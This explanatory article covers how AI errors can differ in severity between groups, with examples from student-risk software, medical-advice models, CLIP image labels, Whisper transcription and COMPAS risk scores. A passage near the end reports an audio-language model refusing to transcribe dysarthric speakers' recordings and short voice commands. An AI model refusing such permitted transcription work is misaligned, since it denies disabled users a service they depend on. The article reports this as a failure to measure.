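# When an AI's mistakes fall into more severe categories for some people

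## What it means for mistakes to differ in kind rather than number

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that sorts people will sometimes sort them wrongly. It may rate a patient as less urgent than she is, predict that a defendant will commit another crime when he will not, or remove a post that broke no rule. Fairness researchers compare how well such systems perform for different groups, such as men and women or native and non-native speakers. The simplest figure to compare is the error rate, the share of a group's cases that the system gets wrong, whatever the kind of mistake. Two groups can have the same error rate but suffer very different amounts of harm, since some mistakes waste a few minutes of a person's time and others lead to a lost job or a month in jail. A severity gap is a difference between groups in how harmful the system's mistakes are, rather than in how many it makes.

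Suppose an AI system makes 500 mistakes in each of two groups of 10,000 people, and an evaluator marks each mistake as mild or severe.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mild mistakes | 450 | 300 |
| Severe mistakes | 50 | 200 |
| Error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Severe-error rate | 0.5% | 2% |

A member of group B has a 1 in 50 chance of suffering a severe mistake, compared with 1 in 200 for a member of group A. An auditor who checked only the overall error rate would conclude that the system treats the two groups alike.

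The severe-error rate is the number of severe mistakes divided by the number of people in the group. Dividing by the number of mistakes instead gives the share of mistakes that are severe, which is 10% for group A and 40% for group B. That share doesn't measure a person's risk. If a third group of 10,000 people had 1,000 mistakes, 100 of them severe, its share would match group A's, but its members would have twice the risk of a severe mistake.

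These numbers don't show why the gap exists. It could come from sparse data about group B or from old prejudices in the records the system learned from. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring such differences, defines unfair behaviour by its impact on people, not by its cause or intent, partly because the causes are hard to tell apart.

### The two-by-two table

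Many systems come down to a yes or a no, and a table with four cells then holds everything that can happen. Suppose a college uses software to find students who are likely to fail a hard mathematics course, so that an adviser can phone them. The condition that the software predicts is failing. Here are the results for 1,000 day students:

| | Student fails | Student passes |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the student | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) |
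| Software does not flag the student | 160 (false negatives) | 640 (true negatives) |

A false positive is a false alarm, where the system detects a condition that is not present. A false negative is a miss. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition who are wrongly flagged, which is 40 of the 680 students who pass, or about 6%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition who are missed, which is 160 of the 320 students who fail, or 50%. The base rate is how common the condition is in the group, or 32% (320 of 1,000). The error rate counts both kinds of mistake and is 20% (200 of 1,000). A college that knew only the error rate would not know that the software misses half of the students it is meant to find.

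The software's yes or no usually comes from a predicted risk. Suppose it gave 200 of the day students an 80% risk of failing and the other 800 a 20% risk. The threshold is the predicted risk above which the system acts, and the college has set it at 50%. If the threshold were 10%, the software would flag everybody, missing no one but causing 680 needless phone calls. At 90% it would flag nobody and miss all 320 students who would fail. According to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, a 50% threshold produces the fewest mistakes overall, but it is the right choice only if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad.

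The software in this example also has calibration, the property that among people given a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. Of the 800 students with a 20% score, 160 fail; of the 200 with an 80% score, 160 fail. Calibration concerns everyone who shares a score and guarantees nothing about any one of them. (The arithmetic assumes that the phone calls do no good. In a real college a warning that leads to help can prevent the failure it predicted, which makes the software harder to check afterwards.)

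Studies in this literature define "positive" differently. In the table, it means only that the system reports the condition, whether or not the condition is welcome. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of real early-warning software for students, makes success the positive class, so its false positive is a struggling student whom the software predicted to succeed. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call a decision positive when it is good for the person concerned, so a wrongful prediction of crime is a false negative. Anyone comparing figures from two studies has to check first how each one defines "positive".

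### Three ways a severity gap arises

**The mix of false alarms and misses can differ between groups.** The college also has 1,000 evening students. The software gives 500 of them an 80% risk of failing and the other 500 a 20% risk. The scores are again calibrated, so 400 of the first 500 fail and 100 of the other 500 do. With the same 50% threshold, the software produces 100 false alarms and 100 misses.

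| | Day students | Evening students |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 32% | 50% |
| Error rate | 20% | 20% |
| False alarms | 40 | 100 |
| Misses | 160 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 6% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 20% |

The score is equally trustworthy for both groups, and the threshold and overall error rate are the same. Yet the errors for day students are mostly misses, while evening students who were going to pass are more than three times as likely to get a needless call as day students who were going to pass. The difference in base rates is enough to cause this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation of the same situation, with 20,000 people in two equal groups and base rates of 50% and 30%. The gap in error rates did not close at any threshold.

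How bad this is depends on how much harm each mistake does, and in the college a miss is probably worse than a phone call. The opposite is true of an email spam filter, because letting an advertisement through only annoys the user, while blocking a job offer deprives them of something. A filter that makes the first mistake may be wrong as often as one that makes the second. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two men and two women who apply for a loan, where one of each could repay it. A system that approves both men and refuses both women is right half the time for either sex, but it wrongly lends to a man and wrongly refuses a woman. Cofone and Strandburg call this pattern disparate asymmetry, and their best-known example is COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will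 reoffend.

**Some errors are further from the truth than others.** Some shops use cameras to estimate a customer's age. If the software estimates that a 30-year-old buying wine is 27, she can still buy it, but if it estimates 16, the shop turns her away. Both estimates are too low, so a count of errors by direction would treat them as the same. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software, measures the size of the error in years. In its 2024 evaluation, NIST found that the average error on a set of visa photos had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 a decade earlier, and that error rates were almost always higher for female faces. But an average doesn't show how errors are spread across people. Software with an average error of 3.1 years could be off by about three years for everyone, or nearly perfect for most people and wildly wrong for a few, and only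 the second would turn many 30-year-olds away.

When a system can give more than two answers, it matters how far a wrong answer is from the right one. In hospital triage, for example, staff sort patients by urgency, and a rating can be one level off or three. Grazioso and colleagues imagine a system with three levels (routine, urgent and emergency) that is right for 85% of patients in every group. In one group, all the mistakes are routine cases rated urgent, which wastes some staff time. In another, all the mistakes are emergencies rated routine. The two groups' mistakes differ in both direction and distance, but comparing accuracy would not reveal either difference.

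Evaluators often lose information about how far a wrong answer is from the right one when they reduce several possible answers to a yes or no. Grazioso and colleagues measured this effect using records of university students who had dropped out, graduated or were still enrolled. They trained a model to predict each student's outcome, then compared how often it made each prediction for men and women with the same true outcome. The largest difference was 15 percentage points when they kept the three outcomes separate, and 9 when they combined graduated and enrolled students into one category.

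**The same error can have different consequences for different people.** Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that standard evaluations treat everyone as interchangeable, so refusing a loan to anyone who would have repaid it counts as one mistake. Their example is two loans of similar size, one for an education and one for a vacation home. Wrongly refusing either loan counts the same, although refusing the education loan may change the course of the applicant's life.

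This kind of gap is the hardest to find, because the two groups' tables can be identical in every cell. The evaluator needs information from outside the system, such as what the refused applicants wanted the money for, or whether they could get it elsewhere. Cofone and Strandburg describe how even a lenient mistake can do more damage in one group than in another. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake and defaults on it ends up worse off financially, and in a close-knit community the trouble spreads to relatives and neighbours. The default also enters the data lenders use to build the next credit score, and may count against other members of the group.

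### Whose harm, and in which situation

A mistake can harm the person the system judges, other people, or the institution that runs the system, and the ranking of mistakes depends on whose harm is counted. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use two tables of costs for a loan decision, one for the lender and one for the applicants. In one version of the lender's table, a refusal costs nothing, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. This suits a business that never learns what happened to the people it turned away. In the applicants' table, the cost comes from wrongful refusals. If a bank wrongly refused 100 people in one neighbourhood and 10 in another, that version of the lender's table would show no cost for either neighbourhood.

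The applicants' table counts every approval as harmless, but Valdrighi and colleagues note that a loan can turn into burdensome debt. More generally, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that the usual error rates implicitly assume that a favourable decision does the same good, or the same harm, to people who differ in what the system is trying to predict. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sets out one remedy, which is to give each of the four cells a value for the person judged, positive for a benefit and negative for a harm, and compare the average between groups.

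In child welfare, which group suffers the worse mistakes can depend on whose harm an evaluator counts. Some agencies use software to predict which children are at risk of abuse. Cofone and Strandburg explain that the software has more data on poor families, so it misses too many at-risk children in better-off families and produces many false accusations against poor ones. Poor families fare worse if the evaluator counts the harm to wrongly accused parents, but if the concern is harm to unprotected children, the worse mistakes may well fall on those in better-off homes. The agency also has an interest in avoiding whichever mistake would bring it the most blame, and Cofone and Strandburg suspect that this interest often shapes the system when the public cannot see its error rates.

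Mistakes can also differ in severity between situations, even without any difference between social groups. Face recognition software may compare one face with one stored photo, as when someone unlocks a phone, or search for one face among many photos, as when police look for a suspect. When NIST published a large study of this software in 2019, its computer scientist Patrick Grother said that a miss on a phone might be just an inconvenience, fixed by a second attempt, whereas a false match in a search through many photos puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. The study's main finding on demographics was that groups differed much more in their rates of false matches than in their rates of misses. Members of a group with more false matches therefore face a somewhat higher chance that a stranger can open their phones, and a higher chance of becoming suspects in a police search.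 Wrongly becoming a suspect is much more serious, though the software may be equally biased in both uses.

For the same reason, no single rate should be equalised in every setting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. For a risk score that a doctor interprets using a single threshold, it prioritises calibration.

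### The order of work

Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* has an evaluator identify the types of harm and the groups that might suffer them, then quantify the harms and compare them across the groups. An evaluator looking for severity gaps follows much the same steps but examines the mistakes themselves more carefully. The evaluator first sorts the mistakes by how much harm they do, ideally without knowing which group each one comes from, and then counts them by group. The evaluator also decides how many mild mistakes are as bad as one severe one. This is a value judgement, and it is easier to defend if the evaluator makes it before seeing which group it favours.

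The evaluator then tests whether chance could explain the difference. In the example with 10,000 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain 50 severe mistakes in one group and 200 in the other. With only 200 people in each group, the same rates would mean one severe mistake and four, a difference chance could easily produce.

Changing the system comes last. Moving the threshold is usually cheaper than training a new model, but it reduces one kind of mistake by increasing another. At the college, a threshold of 10% would put an adviser in touch with all 160 day students the software now misses, but it would also lead to 640 more needless calls. A better model might reduce both kinds of mistake, if the college can get the data to train one.

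## Sorting mistakes into severity classes

Before an evaluator can say that one group suffers worse mistakes than another, someone has to decide which mistakes are worse. The usual tool is a severity scale, which is an ordered list of severity classes, such as mild, serious and critical, each with a written definition.

### Building a scale

The evaluator first lists the wrong outputs a system can produce. Software that transcribes conversations in a clinic might drop an "um", misspell a street name, turn "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding", or add a sentence that nobody spoke. The evaluator then describes what each mistake could lead to, and for whom. A lost "um" usually has no effect, but a doctor who never learns of the bleeding might cancel a follow-up visit. The boundaries between classes should be based on these consequences. Two raters are more likely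 to agree on whether a mistake "could change the treatment" than on whether it is "quite bad".

Next, several people rate the same sample of mistakes without seeing one another's answers. In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians did this for 298 patient remarks from check-up calls after cataract surgery and mock appointments with a general practitioner. They compared each remark with a faulty machine transcript and judged whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. They gave the same answer 79% of the time.

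That figure flatters them. Most of the mistakes were harmless, and two raters who usually answer "no impact" will often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance, and 1 when they always agree. The two clinicians had a kappa of 0.54, so their agreement was about 54% of the way from chance to perfect. They mostly disagreed over whether a mistake had no impact or a minimal one, which is less worrying for finding a severity gap than confusion about the worst class. The clinicians later met to settle the disputed cases. Any disagreement that remains after that adds noise to a comparison between groups.

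A severity scale can have too few classes or too many. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) describes an earlier attempt by Harrington to sort transcription mistakes into "minor" and "potentially major". Most fell into the second class, so the scale couldn't pick out the dangerous ones. The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022) sorts medication errors into nine categories. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), users of an error-reporting database sorted 27 scenarios using these categories. The paper noted that people could read some of the categories as substantially similar.

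### Four scales in use

Most evaluators can adapt an existing severity scheme. The table compares the NCC MERP index with three others: example levels from the guidance that accompanies ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management; Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which translation companies and researchers use to grade translations; and the European Union's AI Act.

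| Scheme | Classes, mildest first | What belongs in the worst class |
|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP | A (could cause an error), B to D (error, no harm), E to H (error, harm), I (death) | An error that may have contributed to or caused a death |
| ISO 14971 guidance | Negligible, minor, serious, critical, catastrophic | Death |
| MQM | Neutral, minor, major, critical | A mistake that makes the text unfit for use or could cause serious harm |
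| EU AI Act | A single class, the "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights |

Severity schemes differ in whether they grade what happened or what could have happened. Under the NCC MERP index, a tenfold overdose is category B if a pharmacist catches it before it reaches the patient, and category I if it kills the patient. Someone who tests an AI system before release has no outcomes to grade, so they have to rate potential harm. ISO 14971 requires separate estimates of a harm's severity and its probability. Rating potential harm removes luck from the comparison, but it also leaves out some real inequality. If one hospital has a pharmacist on duty at night and another doesn't, the same mistake is more dangerous for the second hospital's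 patients.

Severity scales also differ in what they count as harm. NCC MERP groups its categories by what happened to the patient, and counts emotional and psychological damage as harm as well as physical injury. Under the AI Act, a breach of the duties that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. A hiring system that unlawfully turned away older applicants might qualify, though a scale built around injuries would have no class for it. In translation, the same mistake can fall into any class, depending on the text. A wrong preposition is minor in a hotel brochure, but in a drug leaflet it could turn "before meals" into "with meals".

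### Rating harm in medical advice

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give medical advice to patients and doctors. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test of how much harm that advice could do. They started with 100 written questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered details to protect patients' privacy. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249. A panel of 29 physicians rated the actions, with three independently scoring each one from 1 to 9.

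A score of 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a score of 1 meant that taking it could cause severe harm. Scores of 8 and 2 meant the same for moderate harm, and 7 and 3 for mild harm. Scores from 4 to 6 meant the action was a matter of judgement. The researchers counted a mistake as severe only if all three raters had put it in the severe class, and otherwise moved it down a class.

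The reported agreement on appropriate and inappropriate actions was 95.5%, counting the three scores as in agreement if they lay within two points of each other. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 would therefore count as agreement, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The physicians clearly agreed about what a doctor should do, but the figure is much weaker evidence that they agreed on how bad it would be not to do it. Requiring unanimity keeps doubtful cases out of the severe class but undercounts severe mistakes.

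Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe mistake, whereas doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe mistakes were omissions, such as a test or referral the system failed to recommend. Strict grading accounts for some of these omissions, because the grading software often treated an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Even so, an evaluator who looked only for dangerous recommendations would have overlooked most of the severe mistakes.

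The study compares systems, prompts and kinds of mistake, but not groups of patients, so it doesn't show whether, for example, women receive more of the severe omissions than men. The ratings could be used for that comparison, but 100 cases is a small sample. With 50 women, 50 men and a severe-error rate of 10%, the comparison would rest on about five cases with severe errors for each sex.

Expert ratings are also expensive, and NOHARM needed 12,747 of them. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing physicians with a panel of language models. Ellis and colleagues trained a single model to imitate their clinicians. On 50 test remarks, it matched the settled ratings 90% of the time, compared with 94% and 80% for the clinicians' own first ratings. Before using such a judge to compare groups, an evaluator should check its agreement with human raters separately for each group, because a judge that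 underrates harm to one group could hide a gap between them.

Severity ratings can also show which mistakes a system is prone to repeat. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested language models on case notes that contained a clinician's harmful plan for the next step. Other clinicians had graded each plan using World Health Organization classes, from no harm to death, and briefly explained each grade in writing. The researchers could then examine whether the models resisted the deadliest suggestions better than the mild ones.

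### Labels on photographs of faces

Some of the best-known examples of mistakes that differ in kind come from image labelling. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a picture matches any piece of text. A developer can turn it into a classifier by giving it a list of labels, from which it picks the best fit. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) tested it on 10,000 photographs of faces from the FairFace collection. They used 14 ordinary labels that combined a race with a sex, and added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

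CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces a non-human label. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. The pattern by race depends heavily on the kind of label. The last column below adds the two kinds together.

| Race category in FairFace | Non-human label | Crime-related label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
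| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

If all seven labels are put in a single "offensive" class, CLIP treated Black, white and Indian faces about equally badly. But Black faces received non-human labels more than two and a half times as often as white faces. Comparing Black people to apes is an old racist insult, and an evaluator who ranks that as the worst mistake will find a large gap that disadvantages Black people. Someone assessing CLIP for a shop's security cameras might rank "thief" as worse, because it could get a customer stopped at the door. Under that ranking, white and Indian faces fare worst.

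CLIP's mistakes also varied by age. It gave crime-related labels to about 18% of people aged 20 or under, compared with about 12% of those aged 20 to 60, and it gave non-human labels to 14% of the younger group. The researchers then added the label "child" and ran the test again with the same model. The share of people aged 10 to 19 who received either kind of offensive label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share among people in their thirties barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Many of the young people had been labeled as animals or criminals partly because the original list had no better description of them.

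The confidence threshold for showing a label can have a similar effect. When Agarwal and colleagues used CLIP to label photographs of members of the US Congress, the most probable labels included "lawmaker" and "legislator" for both sexes. At a much lower threshold, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

Meta researchers later ran a larger test with a different definition of harm, reported in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The models labeled videos of more than 5,500 people in seven countries, choosing from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard set of object labels, plus "people" and "face". The researchers marked 20 labels as harmful (18 kinds of ape or monkey, "pig" and "cockroach") and called a result harmful if these made up most of a model's five best guesses.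 On average across the models, this happened for 72.9% of videos of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest.

These rates are so high partly because the models had to fill most of their five guesses with something wrong, since hardly any of the test's 1,000 categories fits a human face. Even so, the wrong guesses were far more often insulting for dark-skinned people. Some individuals also fared much worse than average, with 245 people receiving harmful labels in all their videos.

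BLIP-2, a newer model that beat CLIP on standard tests, gave harmful labels to 44.5% of the darkest-skinned group and 6.7% of the lightest. Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that its disparity was worse, because the ratio was nearly seven to one. But BLIP-2 gave fewer harmful labels to people with the darkest skin than the average model did, and the gap in percentage points was also smaller. Which sex received harmful labels more often also varied by model. One version of CLIP gave them to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men.

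More training data can replace one severe mistake with another. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP-type models trained on 400 million or 2 billion captioned pictures. With more data, the models were less likely to label a face as an ape and more likely to label it as a criminal. Among the larger models, the probability of labeling a Black man as a criminal rose by 65%. An audit that tracked only the animal labels would have recorded an improvement.

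All of these models are old by 2026 standards, and today's assistants usually describe a photograph in their own words instead of choosing from a list. To audit one, an evaluator would have to collect its descriptions and sort them into classes, much as researchers already do with speech transcripts.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

Developers of transcription software usually report its word error rate, which compares the machine's transcript with one that a person has made or checked:

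word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

Word error rate counts every word the same. Harrington and colleagues give the example of a person who says "I was at home". Transcripts that read "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" each have a word error rate of 25%, though only the last destroys an alibi. Ellis and colleagues compared word error rate and many other automatic measures with their clinicians' ratings and found that all of them tracked harm poorly. Measures that compare meaning did somewhat better than those that compare words.

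The most serious mistakes may be the ones where the software makes up text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in Whisper, a transcription model that OpenAI released in 2022. The study used interviews with 437 people, cut into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper's invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so the researchers ran the recordings twice in the spring of 2023 and checked by hand the passages that differed. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true number was probably higher, because this method missed inventions that were the same in both runs.

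The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful because the invented text contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, included made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated a broadcaster or website. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and killings. After a sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince, it added "Thank you for watching!" The study counts both as harmful and sorts inventions by type without ranking them, although the passage about killings would be far worse than the thank-you in a transcript of a police interview.

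Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. The difference remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and background. A likely cause is silence, which made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the others. Koenecke and colleagues give the 38% figure only for all speakers together, so the study doesn't show that the text invented for people with aphasia is worse. But invented text is worse than ordinary mishearing, because a reader can guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins" but has no way to guess that a whole sentence is false. Word error rate misses this distinction, since an invented eight-word sentence in a 200-word recording adds four percentage points, the same as eight missing "ums".

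When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which presents a modified Whisper, reports no harmful inventions on the same recordings, though the modified version got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. But the problem persisted in ordinary use. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press investigation in which more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described Whisper making up text.

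Other models invent text too. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran the 187 segments through five competitors' products, but they had picked those segments because Whisper failed on them. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 3,611 difficult clips from companies' earnings calls. Every model invented text, at rates from 21% to 44% of the clips. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed. CrisperWhisper had the lowest rate, but more than a quarter of its inventions severely distorted the meaning.

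Models that invent text about equally often can differ in how severe their inventions are. Nvidia's Canary model invented text in 33.6% of the clips and its Parakeet model in 33.7%. More than 38% of Canary's inventions were severe, while Parakeet's were mostly minor, such as a stray "okay" or "thank you". A language model rated the severity of each invention five times. Its ratings were consistent, but that doesn't show that people would agree with them.

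Many of Whisper's inventions are stock phrases, so one remedy is to delete them from the transcript afterwards. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list for this purpose by running Whisper on audio that contained no speech. Such a list catches "thank you for watching" but not a unique story about a knife, so it works best on some of the milder inventions.

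Other remedies train the model to write nothing when no one is speaking. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, reports that a leading version of Whisper, still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, produced words for 62% of 42 clips of quiet background sound. A Malaysian adaptation trained on audio without speech did so for only 17%. But the adaptation had become less likely to write anything at all, and when a clip did contain a short spoken phrase, it got the phrase right 41% of the time, compared with 70% for the original. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both audio without speech and recordings of the phrases it tends to invent. The best resulting model produced words for 2% of the clips without speech and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. However, its average error across 58 languages rose by about 30%, so the fix may help some speakers while making transcription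 worse for others.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, adjust Whisper's internal signals while it runs, without retraining it. Their method cut the rate of invented text on audio without speech from 31% to about 2%, or to about 4% in a gentler version that applies the adjustment only when Whisper detects likely silence. The gentler version still removed 0.4% to 10% of real speech, depending on the model and the recordings. That speech came from audiobooks. People who speak faintly or with long pauses could well lose more, and a symptom missing from a patient's transcript can be as dangerous as an invented one.

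Newer systems that combine speech recognition with a chatbot can also refuse to transcribe what someone says. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested several on people with dysarthria, whose speech is unclear because they have trouble controlling the muscles involved. One model, Gemma-4-12B, refused to transcribe 2.4% of recordings at first, but roughly 24% when the researchers told it about the speaker's condition. It refused 52% of short digital-assistant commands, apparently because it took them as instructions to itself. For someone who relies on speech to control a device, a refusal may be worse than a misspelled word.

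Accents can also change the kind of mistake. Harrington and colleagues describe earlier work in which most mistakes for speakers of West Yorkshire English were replaced words, while most for speakers of standard southern English were missing words. In their own study of 13 young men with Yorkshire and East Midlands accents, 88.5% of the replacements lost the original meaning. They did not rate the missing words in the same way, but many seemed inconsequential. If that holds more widely, Yorkshire speakers would get the more harmful kind of mistake even at the same word error rate as standard southern speakers.

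### Where raters disagree

Severity also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake in time. *Calm-Whisper* (2025), which proposes another fix for Whisper, argues that reviewers can usually recognise text invented during speech and filter it out. Replaced words appear harder to catch. Harrington and colleagues found that 26.5% of replacements changed the meaning but made sense and sounded like what the speaker had said, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". In a pilot study they describe, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns.

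As with false matches in face recognition, the severity of a transcription mistake depends on what the output is for. Dropping "um" and false starts improves the minutes of a meeting, but those hesitations may be the most important part of the record when a speech therapist is tracking a patient's recovery from a stroke. A severity scale therefore applies to a particular use of a system, and a hospital that borrows one from a call centre should have its own staff and patients rate a sample again.

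People also differ in what they recognise as harm. A rater who doesn't know that a word is a slur will call it harmless. If one rater in five belongs to the group that the slur targets, the other four can outvote that person every time, and overall agreement will still look high. Evaluators can guard against this by recruiting enough raters from each affected group and reporting each group's ratings separately before combining them. Professional background also matters. The physicians in NOHARM rated only medical harm, as instructed, and not financial harm, although an unnecessary scan could be serious for a patient without insurance.

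Hiding group membership from raters normally protects against bias, but it can also keep them from seeing how severe a mistake is. A rater who sees only the label "gorilla" doesn't know whether it was attached to a Black face or a white one, and may miss why it is so offensive. One compromise is to have raters judge each combination of label and group before anyone counts how often it occurs. They then know who would be insulted, but not which group the results will favour. The evaluator can also repeat the comparison with any disputed label moved up or down a class. For CLIP, moving "thief" above "gorilla" changes which group has the worst results, and a fair report would give both versions.

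## Counting false alarms and misses separately: criminal risk scores

Some decisions have only two kinds of mistake to rank by severity. A court deciding whom to release before trial can hold a defendant who would not have committed a crime, or release one who then commits one. Many US courts consult a risk score for this decision. The best-studied is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe. The news organisation ProPublica audited it in 2016, and researchers have argued about the results ever since.

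### The Broward County counts

Most people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answered a long questionnaire, which COMPAS used to score them from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and looked up each defendant's later arrests. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe's guide said supervision agencies are more interested in these scores than in low ones. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

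| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low, no new arrest (true negatives) | 1,139 | 990 |
| Rated higher, no new arrest (false positives) | 349 | 805 |
| Rated low, new arrest (false negatives) | 461 | 532 |
| Rated higher, new arrest (true positives) | 505 | 1,369 |
| Base rate | 39% | 51% |
| Error rate | 33% | 36% |
| False positives as a share of errors | 43% | 60% |
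| False positive rate | 23% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 28% |

Downey (2018) recomputed the counts from ProPublica's data file and got exactly the same numbers.

The error rates are only three percentage points apart, but the kinds of error differ much more. Among Black defendants, 22% got a false alarm and 14% got a miss, compared with 14% and 19% of white defendants. A false alarm harms the defendant, whereas a miss favours the defendant and may harm someone else. Black defendants therefore did worse on both counts, with more of the errors that harm defendants and fewer of those that favour them. For society as a whole, the comparison depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and the two groups' errors are equally bad if a miss is about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

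Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold too low. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows how such a gap can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a court adds 30 days in jail for everyone with a higher-risk rating. Among defendants who would not be arrested again, the average Black defendant would serve 13.5 extra days and the average white defendant 7. Judges can overrule a score, so this example illustrates the mechanism and doesn't estimate what happened in Florida. Some agencies also use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, in which case a high score may be a benefit.

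### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that a higher-risk rating meant much the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with that rating, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white were arrested again. According to ProPublica, the company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are spread differently.

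Northpointe and ProPublica counted the same false positives, defendants rated higher risk who had no new arrest, but divided them by different totals. Northpointe divided by everyone rated higher risk, which gives 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants. ProPublica divided by everyone with no new arrest, which gives 45% and 23%. The two rates are easy to confuse, and ProPublica's own follow-up article wrongly described the 45% as a share of the Black defendants whom COMPAS had rated higher risk.

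Northpointe's percentages help a judge, who knows the score and has to guess the outcome. ProPublica's percentages show a defendant who is not going to reoffend the chance of getting a damaging label anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

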